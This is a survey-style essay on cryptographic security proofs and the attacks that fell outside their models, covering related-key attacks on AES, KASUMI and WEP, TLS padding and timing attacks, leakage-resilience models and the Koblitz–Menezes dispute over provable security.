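By 2003, resistance to related-key attacks was an explicit goal for most new block ciphers, but nobody had defined it. Bellare and Kohno (2003), in *A Theoretical Treatment of Related-Key Attacks*, proposed a definition based on the two-world game. As before, the game picks a secret key K at random. The attacker now submits a message block x and a function φ that changes the key, such as "add 1" or "flip the last bit".

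In the game's real world, the oracle encrypts x with the actual cipher under the changed key φ(K). In the random world, it instead uses a cipher that applies an independent random permutation to blocks for each key. The formula for the attacker's advantage is the same as in the original game.

The definition also includes a list, Φ, of the functions the attacker may use, so a cipher can be secure against related-key attacks only for a particular Φ.

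This restriction is necessary because no cipher can resist every kind of relation. If Φ contains a function that maps every key to one fixed key, the attacker knows the new key and can encrypt the same input and compare the result with the oracle's. For 128-bit blocks, a single query gives an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸.

Banning such functions isn't enough. Suppose the attacker can add any number to the key and flip any of its bits. Adding 1 to a key that ends in 0 has the same effect as flipping its last bit. If the key ends in 1, the addition carries and the results differ. The attacker learns the last bit by checking whether both changes lead to the same encryption, and can find the other bits in the same way. Recovering a 128-bit key takes 255 queries, and the method works on practically any block cipher, however well designed.

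Either kind of change alone is much less harmful. Bellare and Kohno proved that if the attacker may only add numbers, or may only flip bits, an ideal cipher with a k-bit key limits the advantage to

r × r′ / 2ᵏ,

where r is the number of different changes the attacker uses and r′ the number of keys it tries out. With a 128-bit key, four changes and 2³² trial keys, this is 2⁻⁹⁴. So additions alone and bit flips alone are reasonable targets for a designer, while the combination is impossible.

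Related-key attacks can break schemes that have ordinary security proofs. Bellare and Kohno describe simple attacks of this kind on two designs whose proofs rely on a hard mathematical problem. They emphasise that the attacks do not contradict the proofs, since nobody had claimed that the designs resisted them. Bellare and Cash, in *PRFs and PRPs Provably-Secure against RKAs* (2010), later gave the first designs proven secure against useful classes of key relations under standard assumptions, but these designs are not practical.

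### AES and KASUMI

AES has three versions, with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and its designers intended it to resist related-key attacks. In 2009, Biryukov, Khovratovich and Ivica Nikolić published a first attack on the full AES-256, but it worked for only one key in 2³⁵. Later that year, *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, by Biryukov and Khovratovich, presented attacks on both versions that worked for every key.

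Both attacks exploit the key schedule, which spreads small differences slowly, so a difference introduced through the key can cancel one inside the cipher. Each attack uses four related keys. The one on AES-256 needs 2⁹⁹·⁵ encrypted blocks and about as many steps of computation. This is far below the 2²⁵⁶ steps needed to try every key, and even below the 2¹²⁸ needed for AES-128, the version with the shortest keys. But it is still out of reach, since a billion machines that each processed a billion blocks per second would need about 28,000 years. Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues themselves called these requirements "non-practical" in a later talk, *Practical Key Recovery Attacks on AES-256 Variants*.

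KASUMI fared worse the following year. It was the basis of A5/3, a new encryption standard for mobile phone calls that about 40% of the world's three billion handsets already supported. KASUMI's designers had started from an older cipher, MISTY, and simplified the key schedule to make the hardware smaller and faster. They wrote that they expected related-key attacks to fail.

Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010), in *A Practical-Time Attack on the A5/3 Cryptosystem Used in Third Generation GSM Telephony*, recovered the full 128-bit key with four related keys, 2²⁶ blocks of data (about half a gigabyte of encrypted text) and 2³² steps. In 100 runs, they had enough data to find the key 78 times. About half the runs took less than two hours on one processor core of an ordinary computer. According to them, no published attack at the time could break the full MISTY faster than trying every key,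 and their own method relied on coincidences introduced when MISTY was redesigned as KASUMI, the cipher used in A5/3.

| Attack | Related keys | Data (blocks) | Time (steps) | Trying every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-192, Biryukov and Khovratovich | 4 | 2¹²³ | 2¹⁷⁶ | 2¹⁹² |
| AES-256, Biryukov and Khovratovich | 4 | 2⁹⁹·⁵ | 2⁹⁹·⁵ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| KASUMI, Dunkelman and colleagues | 4 | 2²⁶ | 2³² | 2¹²⁸ |

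The four KASUMI keys differ only by flipped bits, so Bellare and Kohno's bound applies to them. For an ideal cipher, the bound limits an attacker who tries 2³² keys to an advantage of 2⁻⁹⁴. The high success rate therefore comes from a weakness in KASUMI, not from access to four related keys alone.

Even so, the result did not let anyone listen to phone calls. The attacker needs encryptions and decryptions of chosen blocks under four keys with particular differences. The phone standard runs KASUMI under two keys that differ by a fixed constant, which is not enough for the attack. Dunkelman and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might not apply to how phones use the cipher, and advised against using KASUMI wherever an attacker could obtain related keys.

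### WEP supplied the related keys itself

WEP, the original encryption standard for Wi-Fi, gave attackers related keys without any effort on their part. It used RC4, a cipher that turns a key into a stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender combines with the message. Using a key twice would produce the same stream twice, so the designers of WEP formed a new key for each packet by putting a changing 24-bit number in front of the network's secret key. Receivers needed this number, so senders transmitted it unencrypted.

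Anyone within radio range could thus collect packets encrypted under thousands of different keys, which all began with known bytes and ended in the same secret. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that for some of these known bytes, the start of the keystream reveals information about the secret. Other researchers used this to recover a real network's key the same year. By 2007 Erik Tews, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Andrei Pyshkin needed about 40,000 packets for a 50% chance of finding a 104-bit key, and in good conditions they could collect that many in under a minute.

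SSL, the predecessor of TLS, also used RC4 but hashed its key material first. This removed any simple relation between keys, so the attack on WEP did not work against SSL.

Kelsey and colleagues had already warned in 1996 that protocols which send part of the key data unencrypted may be vulnerable, because an attacker then has some control over what enters the key schedule. They also cited a finding that one in 256 RC4 keys is of a recognisable type, and that the first byte of output from such a key has a 13.8% chance of revealing 16 bits of the key.

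### A practical break or a warning?

Whether a related-key attack is practical depends on how much computation it takes and whether a real system gives the attacker the keys it needs. The AES attacks are impractical because of the computation alone. The KASUMI attack takes little computation, but phones don't give the attacker the necessary keys. WEP did, and the attack on it also took little computation, so it was practical.

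Real systems supply related keys more often than one might expect. Kelsey and colleagues knew of at least one message encryption program that used K, K + 1, K + 2 and so on for successive messages. They admitted that the obvious scenario, in which an attacker can change a secret key without being able to read it, is strange. They also described a key distribution protocol in which an attacker could flip bits of the new key in transit. The two parties then end up with different keys, and the receiver decrypts the message to garbage. If the receiver shares this garbage with somebody to find out what went wrong, the attacker may see it. The protocol's designers had believed that it did not need to protect keys against changes.

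Each such trick yields only one related key, and people would probably notice a long series of failed connections. Kelsey and colleagues concluded that an attack with one related key and 2³² known messages should be very worrying, while one that needs 2³² chosen keys seems impractical. By this standard, the KASUMI attack's four keys are not an unreasonable number. Its need for chosen messages in both encryption and decryption is probably the greater obstacle.

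A related-key weakness that is irrelevant in one application can be serious in another. Many hash functions contain a block cipher and feed the message into it as the key, so anyone who chooses the message also chooses the key. In *Distinguisher and Related-Key Attack on the Full AES-256*, Biryukov, Khovratovich and Nikolić studied a common construction of this kind, whose security proof treats the cipher as ideal. They showed that certain patterns in the output take far less work to find with AES-256 than with an ideal cipher. The weakness contradicts an assumption of the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to tamper with a stored key. This was not a practical attack, because finding the patterns takes more than 2⁶⁷ steps.

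The designers of AES were not impressed by the related-key attacks. In *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES*, Daemen and Rijmen (2012) tried to define which key changes an attacker would need for the attack on AES-256. Their first version gave the attacker enough freedom to recover most of the key of any cipher with about 500 queries. They could exclude this only by tailoring the permitted changes to the attack, which they called "contrived". In their view, such attacks are mainly useful as a step towards conventional ones. The best conventional attacks at the time, described by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, need only one key but shorten the search for a 128-bit key by only a factor of less than four, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁶·¹.

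Daemen and Rijmen also asked whether ciphers should have to resist related-key attacks, since dropping the requirement could allow simpler and faster key schedules. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but their argument that an attack should not count if the same key changes would break every cipher is sound, and follows from Bellare and Kohno's results. Biryukov and Khovratovich favored keeping the requirement. Designers usually want a cipher that people can use in any protocol without further analysis, which includes resistance to related-key attacks.

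The history of WEP supports Biryukov and Khovratovich here, because protocol designers may not know they are creating related keys. But WEP's designers could have avoided the problem by hashing the key first, and a protocol that does this doesn't need a cipher with special resistance to related-key attacks. Daemen and Rijmen note that protocols without related keys are not necessarily less efficient.

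Faults are harder to rule out than related keys, because a protocol designer can choose how to generate keys but can't guarantee that a processor will never miscalculate. The RSA attack was theoretical when Boneh and colleagues published it. It became practical, with no change in the mathematics, because people found ways to cause the errors, first in smart cards and later through software.

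## Why did improved security models not end the attacks?

When an attack uses an ability that a security definition leaves out, researchers can add that ability to the definition and look for a new proof. Bellare and Kohno did this for related keys. Researchers and standards writers made several such repairs for the web protocol TLS between 2001 and 2013, and each time an attack exploited a detail that the latest model or repair had left out. Other researchers tried to avoid this cycle with models that cover whole classes of leaks at once.

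### A proof about TLS without padding

TLS sends data in pieces called records. In every version before 1.3, a program could protect a record by first computing a MAC (message authentication code), a short tag that depended on the record and a secret key and let the receiver detect changes. The program then appended the tag, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted everything with cipher block chaining (CBC). The padding had a fixed format in which three bytes of padding, for example, all had the value 2. The tag covered the record but not the padding.

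Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, showed that computing the MAC tag first and encrypting afterwards is not safe in general. His counterexample is a perfectly secret cipher that begins by writing each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10. If an attacker flips both bits of an encrypted pair, 01 becomes 10, which still means 1, so the receiver accepts the message. But 00 becomes 11, which is invalid, so the receiver rejects it. The attacker can therefore read the text bit by bit by watching which altered messages the receiver accepts, even if the MAC is perfect. Krawczyk concluded that a protocol meant to work with any secure cipher and any secure MAC must encrypt first and compute the tag over the encrypted text.

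For CBC, however, he proved that the order used in TLS is secure. His bound on the attacker's chance of forging a message is Q²/2ⁿ plus terms for breaking the MAC, where Q is the number of n-bit blocks involved. For 2⁴⁰ blocks of AES output, Q²/2ⁿ is only 2⁻⁴⁸. He wrote in the abstract that implementations using CBC "are safe".

The theorem was about a simpler scheme than TLS. The scheme had no padding, messages had to fill a whole number of blocks, the tag took up exactly one block, and the sender chose a new random starting value for every message. Krawczyk stated these conditions in his definitions and warned that seemingly innocuous changes to the encryption could be fatal. He also mentioned padding as a common reason for encoding a message before encrypting it. But the abstract contained no such reservation about CBC.

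Both simplifications mattered. TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous record as the starting value for the next, rather than choosing a new value each time. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo's BEAST attack exploited this to recover plaintext. Other researchers had already exploited the padding.

### Timing a padding error

In CBC, the receiver decrypts each block and combines the result with the preceding encrypted block. A change to one encrypted block therefore causes the same change in the plaintext of the next. Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 that an attacker can use this to read messages if the receiver reveals whether the padding was valid. The attacker varies a byte until the receiver accepts the padding, which takes at most 256 attempts. Valid padding has a known format, so the attacker then knows the value of the altered plaintext byte and can work out the original. Cryptographers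 call a receiver that reveals this a padding oracle.

TLS seemed safe from padding oracle attacks because it encrypts its error messages and ends the session after any error, so the attacker's next attempt is against a new key. In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. OpenSSL skipped the MAC check when the padding was wrong, so it returned a padding error sooner than a MAC error. They sent the longest records allowed, which increased the difference to about 2 milliseconds on a local network, similar to the random variation in a single measurement.

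The researchers got around the broken sessions by targeting a password that a mail program sends again each time it connects. Outlook Express, set up with five mail folders, logged in 60 times an hour by default and kept trying despite the errors. For a 50% chance of success, the attack needed 166 sessions if the password was an eight-character dictionary word and 4,239 if it was eight random bytes. If the program checked for mail every minute, 166 sessions took about half an hour. The researchers had to force the server to use a block cipher because Outlook preferred RC4.

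OpenSSL's developers had already responded to Vaudenay by using the same error message for both failures. They now made the program compute a MAC even after a padding error, which, according to OpenSSL, gave "(nearly) uniform timing". Canvel and colleagues argued that the protocol was at fault because it offered so many ways to implement it wrongly. They proposed padding the message first and computing the MAC over the padded message. The receiver could then reject an altered message before looking at its padding.

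TLS 1.1, published in 2006, kept the old order and adopted a countermeasure like OpenSSL's. If the padding is wrong, the receiver treats the record as if it had no padding and checks the MAC anyway. The time this check takes still depends slightly on the length of the data. The standard mentions this difference but describes it as probably too small to exploit.

### A stronger proof and its stated condition

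In *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton gave the first security proof for TLS with its actual padding. They also proved a stronger property. TLS allows extra padding to hide the length of a message, because lengths alone can reveal which websites someone visits or what they say in an internet phone call. The usual security games don't cover this, because the attacker's two messages must be equally long. In the game for this stronger property, the two messages may differ in length. The attacker chooses both messages and the length of the encrypted text, then has to tell which message the oracle encrypted.

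Their analysis exposed a weakness that the simpler models had missed. Suppose a message of m bits, a tag of τ bits and at least one byte of padding fit into a single n-bit block, so that

m + τ ≤ n − 8.

If the authentication tag is short and the sender uses extra padding, an attacker can turn one valid encrypted record into another that decrypts to the same message, and use this to tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". A standardised extension of TLS already allowed 80-bit tags. With AES, a program that combined these tags with extra padding would have put messages of up to 40 bits, or five characters, at risk. Ordinary tags had at least 160 bits, which is too long for the attack, and the proof holds for them. Paterson and colleagues knew of no vulnerable program and contacted people working on the standard. In this case, modelling a neglected detail exposed a problem before it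 reached users.

The proof assumed that all decryption errors look alike in wording and timing. The paper's introduction, unlike Krawczyk's abstract, stated this condition and warned that the results might not apply without it. The paper's main advice was to stop using this construction. According to bristolcrypto's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012), Shrimpton answered that question in a talk with yes and three caveats, including "in the right model" and "with the right parameters".

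A year later Paterson helped to show that real programs did not meet the condition. In *Lucky Thirteen*, AlFardan and Paterson measured the timing difference that the TLS 1.1 standard had dismissed. The hash functions inside the MAC process data in chunks of 64 bytes. If the padding is valid, the receiver removes it before checking the MAC, which can leave one less chunk to process than if the padding is invalid. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header that go into the MAC, which happen to make the data lengths suit the attacker.

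Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to this attack, a variant of it or an older attack. They considered the basic attack a mostly theoretical threat because, on a local network, it needed about 2²³ sessions (8.4 million) to recover one block of text. They estimated that an attacker with malicious code in the victim's browser could recover a login cookie with about 2¹³ sessions per byte. The attack was fully practical, even from a distance, against DTLS, a relative of TLS used for voice calls and games. DTLS can continue a session after an error, so the attacker can repeat and amplify the measurements.

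Pironti and colleagues had independently found essentially the same timing difference, but thought it was too small to measure over a network. Royal Holloway, the university where AlFardan and Paterson worked, noted that people had believed CBC in TLS was secure once programs included the earlier countermeasures.

AlFardan and Paterson wrote that their attack limited the 2011 theorem's relevance to practice but did not contradict it. Koblitz and Menezes take this to mean that the theorem doesn't apply to practice at all. They were right about the programs in use at the time, but the theorem would apply to a program that met the condition.

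The Lucky Thirteen attack was difficult to fix. According to the blog ImperialViolet (2013), a proper fix required constant-time code for checking every decrypted record. The post warned against removing only the most obvious timing differences and hoping the rest were too small to matter, since the amplification used against DTLS works on any that remain. Even later fixes were incomplete. A security notice from TrustedFirmware describes a variant in which an attacker on the same machine watches the cache to learn how long the MAC computation took.

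### Dropping the construction

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) dropped CBC instead of repairing it again. As Assured's *TLS 1.3 in a nutshell* explains, only authenticated encryption remains, in which a single algorithm handles both secrecy and integrity. Koblitz and Menezes write that the standard mandates GCM, but it also allows other such algorithms, including ChaCha20-Poly1305. A receiver using these algorithms rejects an altered record before acting on its contents, so there is no separate padding error to leak.

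Krawczyk's general advice in 2001 to encrypt first and then compute the tag would also have prevented the padding attacks. But changing a protocol that millions of computers share is slow. Authenticated encryption became available in TLS 1.2, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. The revised TLS 1.3 standard (Rescorla, 2026) lists the TLS 1.2 standard as obsolete.

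Models of TLS have continued to gain detail. In *Partially Specified Channels*, Patton and Shrimpton treat the TLS 1.3 standard as an incomplete description that many different programs can satisfy. This at least brings into the model the details that a standard leaves to programmers.

### The same cycle in SSH and elsewhere

SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, went through a shorter version of this cycle. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre published repairs to its encryption in 2004, with a security proof. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered plaintext from SSH connections with an attack that the proof did not cover.

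An SSH packet begins with its own length, encrypted. The receiver has to decrypt the length to know how much data to wait for, so it does this before it can check the MAC. Brumley explains that an attacker can learn the decrypted length by counting how many bytes the server reads before responding. The 2004 model left this attack out because its decryption oracle received a complete encrypted packet and answered once. In 2010 Paterson and Watson proved SSH secure with a different encryption mode, in a model where the attacker may deliver a packet in pieces.

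Other protocols repeated old mistakes. The XML encryption standard came out in 2002, four years after Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA padding, yet its error handling made the same kind of attack possible. The standard also used CBC encryption, and in 2011 Jager and Somorovsky found that servers revealed information when the decrypted text contained malformed characters. The leak came from the software that parsed the decrypted text, so a perfect padding check would not have prevented it.

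A simplification that makes no difference in a security model can still hide a practical attack. The usual game for a message authentication code (MAC) lets the attacker request tags but not ask whether a guessed tag is correct. Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin proved, according to Koblitz and Menezes, that access to such a check does not help an attacker forge messages, which would seem to justify leaving it out. But the time a device takes to check a tag can help with forgery, and designers whose model omits the check have no reason to consider that timing.

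### Modelling leakage in general

Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a broader approach in 2004, which they called physically observable cryptography. Its central assumption is that only computation leaks information. An attacker may learn something about data whenever a device uses them, but data that sit unused in memory stay secret. Many physical measurements fit this assumption, but cold boot attacks violate it. In these attacks, the attacker cuts a computer's power and reads keys from the memory chips before their contents fade.

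Later models also allow leakage from memory but limit its amount. In the simplest one, the attacker may choose any function f and receives f(K), where K is the secret key, as long as the answers add up to at most δ bits. The effect on the attacker's uncertainty is easy to bound. The min-entropy of K, written H∞(K), is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, so a random 256-bit key has a min-entropy of 256. Brydon gives the inequality

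average of H∞(K | f(K)) ≥ H∞(K) − δ.

After 128 bits leak, a random 256-bit key still has at least 128 bits of min-entropy on average. The designer then has to show that the scheme remains secure when the attacker has 128 bits of information about the key. Schemes that achieve this are called leakage-resilient.

A limit on the number of leaked bits is a poor fit for real measurements. A recording of a device's power consumption can be far longer than the key and still contain little information about the key. Some models therefore limit how much the leak reduces the key's min-entropy. Others use a key so large that nobody could extract all of it, and still others allow any leak from which computing the key is infeasible.

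Small leaks can also add up to far more than the length of the secret key. Brumley describes LadderLeak, an attack that recovers a signing key from less than one bit of leakage per signature, given about 2³³ signatures. Models of continual leakage therefore limit the leakage per period and have the device regularly replace its secret key with an equivalent one.

### Splitting the secret into shares

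Masking is a more practical defence that comes with its own proofs. The device splits each secret value into random shares and calculates only with those. With three shares,

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃,

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Any two of the shares reveal nothing about x, so an attacker has to combine information about all three. If the measurements are noisy, this becomes much harder with each additional share.

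Suresh Chari and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 1999 for a simple model of power consumption. Emmanuel Prouff and Matthieu Rivain extended the approach to whole computations in 2013. The central assumptions are that each measurement gives the attacker only a little information about each share, say ε bits, and that the shares leak independently. The number of measurements an attacker needs then grows roughly as 1/εᵈ for d shares. If ε is 0.01, the attacker needs about 100 measurements without masking, 10,000 with two shares and a million with three, ignoring constant factors.

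The independence assumption can fail in ordinary hardware. If a processor overwrites one share with another in the same storage location, its power consumption depends on how many bits differ between the two. A single measurement then reveals information about a combination of shares. In the worst case, this roughly halves the number of shares the attacker has to deal with separately.

### Making the observations independent of the secret

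A stricter approach is the program counter model of David Molnar and colleagues, the 2004–2005 model that cache attacks later undermined. It doesn't limit how much the attacker learns from an observation. Instead, the observation must be the same for every key. Let T(k, x) be the sequence of instructions that a program executes with secret key k and public input x. The program is secure in this model if

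T(k, x) = T(k′, x)

for any two keys k and k′. If every instruction also takes a fixed time, the total running time cannot depend on the key. The model was meant to reflect what programmers of smart cards were already doing. The stricter rules for constant-time code keep the same equation but include in T every memory address that the program accesses.

Even this version does not cover instructions with variable timing, as in KyberSlash, or compilers that change T, as in Clangover. Neither problem was new. On some older ARM chips, a multiplication took between 2 and 5 clock cycles, depending on how many leading zeros one of the numbers had. In 2016 Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a Microsoft compiler had turned constant-time source code for Curve25519, a public-key system, into a program whose timing depended on the secret. They showed how an attacker could recover the complete private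 key with modest computing power.

### Can anyone guarantee the bound?

Koblitz and Menezes criticised leakage resilience in *Another look at security definitions* (2013) and again in their later survey. They ask how anyone could be sure that every attack on a real device stays below the assumed limit on leakage. The amount of leakage depends on how the manufacturer built the device, how close the attacker can get and what other software does, none of which is part of the scheme that the theorem describes. They think looking for a formal model of all side channels is hopeless and recommend specific countermeasures instead.

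They also object to the added complexity. A scheme designed to survive the loss of half its key is usually slower and more complicated than an ordinary one. The complexity gives attackers more places to look and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. Users could therefore trust a device more because of the proof, even though the device is less secure.

Brydon reaches similar conclusions about public-key schemes, but his view is not independent, because he wrote his thesis under Menezes and based it on Koblitz and Menezes's paper. He still thinks some of the techniques could prove useful. Daniel Wichs, who has helped design leakage-resilient schemes, has acknowledged that the model may not be the right one and called for better empirical work on whether it covers realistic attacks.

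Researchers who evaluate real devices make a more limited claim. In 2009, François-Xavier Standaert, Tal Malkin and Moti Yung proposed assessing an implementation by estimating how much information its measurements contain and how often particular attacks succeed. An engineer can use such measurements to estimate ε for a masked device and decide how many shares it needs. This partly answers the objection, because the limit now comes from evidence about the device. But the estimate holds only for the equipment and methods the evaluators used, and a better probe could raise it.

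The rules for constant-time code allow no leakage, so there is no amount to estimate. Software can check whether a compiled program follows them. One tool, TIMECOP, adapts a program that warns programmers when their code uses memory before its contents have been set. Testers mark the secret key as unset memory, and the tool then reports every branch or memory address that depends on the key. Since TIMECOP examines the compiled program, it can find leaks that the compiler introduced, as in Clangover. KyberSlash extended this method to instructions with variable timing and used it to test many implementations on different types of processor.

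Another tool, dudect, runs a function on two kinds of input and tests statistically whether the running times differ. It doesn't need a model of the processor, so it can detect effects that no rule covers. But it cannot locate the source of a leak, and small leaks may take millions of measurements to detect.

Showing that these methods find leaks is easier than counting the attacks they prevent, but BoringSSL provides a good example of prevention. Programs often store private keys as text and must convert them back into numbers. In 2017, BoringSSL's developers replaced the lookup table for this conversion with constant-time arithmetic as a precaution, without needing to estimate how much the table might leak. Sieck and colleagues later showed that the conversion leaked parts of RSA private keys in five other libraries, including OpenSSL and Mozilla's NSS.

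The rules do not help if a standard requires a program to process some secrets differently from others. Before version 1.3, TLS required programs using one form of Diffie-Hellman key agreement to remove leading zeros from the shared secret before processing it. The processing time could therefore depend on the number of zeros, and the Raccoon attack exploited this in several libraries that shared no code. SSH has a similar requirement, but the researchers could not exploit it because SSH uses new keys for every session. A checking tool can report such a leak, but a programmer cannot remove it without violating the standard.

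## Do these attacks discredit provable security?

Most of the padding, timing and related-key attacks broke systems without disproving the theorems about them. Cryptographers have disagreed about how useful a theorem is in such cases since Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes posted *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They wrote that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Both were insiders, as Koblitz is one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography and Menezes had helped to design MQV, a widely standardised key-agreement protocol.

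The *Journal of Cryptology* published the paper in 2007. In *Editor's Note*, the journal's editor, Maurer (2007), called it a "position paper" and acknowledged that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Goldreich (2006) had already called the paper's claims "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. Later that year, Koblitz (2007) took the dispute to a wider audience of mathematicians with *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) wrote that publishing that article was inexcusable, though he granted that the earlier papers had made some valid points.

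### Five objections

Koblitz and Menezes have five main complaints about security proofs: inadequate definitions, weak assumptions, wrong proofs, loose bounds and a misleading name. Out-of-model attacks fall under inadequate definitions. One of their main examples is TLS, where each new model missed the detail that the next attack used.

Under the standard definition, which dates from 1984, a digital signature scheme is secure if an attacker can't forge a signature on a new message. The definition doesn't cover an attacker who creates a second key under which somebody else's genuine signature is also valid. Nobody had a reason to claim another person's handwritten signature as their own, but in an online lottery where players sign their chosen numbers, a cheat with such a key could collect the winnings. In 2015 a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, turned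 out to be vulnerable to this kind of attack. According to Koblitz and Menezes, an attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the developers fixed the protocol before using it.

Weak assumptions are a different problem. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and Halevi presented a tool called an approximate multilinear map, and many new designs soon relied on it. Researchers proposed four versions of the hardness assumption behind these designs, and others showed that all four were false. The attacks stayed within the security definition and worked because the supposedly hard problem was easy. An assumption in theoretical computer science also failed in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).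 Deployed ciphers did not rely on that hypothesis.

A false assumption and a model that is too narrow need different repairs. Careful programming won't fix a false assumption, so the designer needs larger keys or a different hard problem. Larger keys may help very little if the model is too narrow. For example, doubling the length of an RSA key only doubles the number of queries in Manger's attack.

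Wrong security proofs are common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for protocols of practical importance, seven of which appeared at the Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences. Some of the flaws were harmless. For example, researchers found a correct proof for the authentication code EMAC. But the encryption method XLS turned out to be completely insecure. Phillip Rogaway published the encryption scheme OCB2 in 2004. It became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks on it appeared only in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame conference deadlines and reviewers who are not expected to read the proofs.

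Proof-checking software does not fix a model that is too narrow. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on one option of TLS 1.3 that causes a client to misidentify the party it is communicating with. Several teams had already analysed that option, some with automated tools. Drucker and Gueron warned that such tools can produce incorrect or incomplete proofs if the model leaves out an assumption.

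Then there are proofs that are correct but too loose. The solver that a reduction builds from an attack may be far slower than the attack itself. Suppose that the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps and that the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰. The theorem then guarantees only that an attack takes about

2⁸⁰ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴⁰ steps,

which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in 18 minutes. Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally ignore this loss when they recommend key sizes. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS claimed 128 bits of security for one set of parameters, but in 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ steps. The attack didn't contradict the proof, which made no claim about any particular key size.

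Damgård replies in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that even a loose reduction rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem. Bleichenbacher's attack on the old RSA padding was one, since it decrypted messages without making RSA itself any easier to solve. This is a good answer when the loss is moderate, as in the example above, where the theorem still excludes every attack that takes much less than 2⁴⁰ steps. But Koblitz and Menezes cite an estimated loss of 2⁵⁰⁴ for a well-known reduction in lattice-based cryptography, and a theorem that loose excludes nothing at practical key sizes.

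Hardly anybody defends the name "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes think that "proof" suggests complete certainty and discourages non-specialists from asking questions, so they prefer "argument". Goldreich also finds the term "provable security" inappropriate, arguing that "provable" adds nothing to a valid claim of security. Damgård gives four reasons why the term misleads people, including that a proof always depends on a model of what the attacker can do.

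Engineers may take the name "provable security" literally. In *Provable Security in the Real World*, Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) feared that practitioners who did so would lose confidence in the whole field after an attack outside the model. Cryptographers had encouraged this reading. Koblitz and Menezes recall that, about two decades before their survey, Shoup wrote that a reduction essentially rules out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined". That is true of shortcuts within the security game, but not of attacks that use information from outside it, such as a leaked error message.

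### Removing checks that the proof doesn't need

Koblitz and Menezes also argue that proofs can make protocols worse. A designer who builds a protocol around a proof may regard a step as a waste of time if the proof doesn't use it. Their main example is HMQV, Krawczyk's variant of MQV.

In MQV, each party checks that the public key it receives has the right mathematical form. The check can be slow, but it prevents a known attack. MQV had no security proof, although the US National Security Agency had chosen it to protect government information. In *HMQV*, Krawczyk set out to prove a version without the check secure, and claimed to have proven that the gain in speed did not affect security.

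In *Another look at HMQV*, Menezes (2005) showed that leaving out the check made the protocol vulnerable to the old attack. His repaired version was no faster than MQV. Krawczyk accepted that some check was necessary but disputed other parts of the criticism.

Krawczyk's model allowed what the attacker did to HMQV, so this was not an out-of-model attack. The theorem was wrong, and a correct proof would have needed the check. Barak's (2007) *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* therefore treats the story as a success for careful definitions and proofs, which it says lead step by step to more secure protocols. That is partly right, since a precise claim is easier to refute, and Menezes responded within the year. But MQV, which had no proof, had included the check from the start.

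The signature attacks are better evidence for keeping spare safeguards. If the standards had required signers to include their public key in the message, and recipients to check that it was there, the usual attacks with a second key would have failed. The 1984 definition gives designers no reason to add this step, because a scheme can be proved secure without it.

Proofs also lead designers to add ingredients, and here Damgård takes the opposite view: an ingredient that seems to serve only the proof may stop an attack nobody has thought of. He describes an eavesdropper who records all the encrypted messages on a network and then breaks into some of its computers, choosing each target based on what the previous ones revealed. Damgård knew of no proof that ordinary public-key encryption limits the eavesdropper to reading the messages sent to those computers, though this seems obvious. A special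 kind of encryption has such a proof, but the known versions need extra communication and new keys for every message. Most practitioners use the ordinary kind, and Damgård sees nothing wrong with this as long as they understand the risk.

An ingredient added to make a proof possible can also make a scheme vulnerable. Many cryptographers distrust the random oracle model, which treats hash functions as perfectly random, and have designed schemes with proofs that avoid it. Some of these schemes use pairings, a type of function on elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes report that essentially the only pairing-based schemes known to be directly vulnerable to faults in the pairing calculation are those designed to avoid random oracles. The fault attack depends on the same feature that allows the new proof.

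Each camp takes the position on random oracles that one might expect from the other. Goldreich, who defends rigour, would abolish the random oracle model because people mistake security in the model for real security. Koblitz and Menezes consider it relatively harmless because the only schemes known to fail because of it are contrived.

### Bluetooth: a proof about a slightly different protocol

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange values and use them to calculate a shared secret key. In the mode that Lindell studied, each device then displays a six-digit number that depends on the exchanged values, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. If an attacker has replaced the values in transit, the numbers should differ. Lindell gave his "rigorous proof" of the mode's security in 2009, noting that people often discover flaws in unproven key exchange protocols many years after release.

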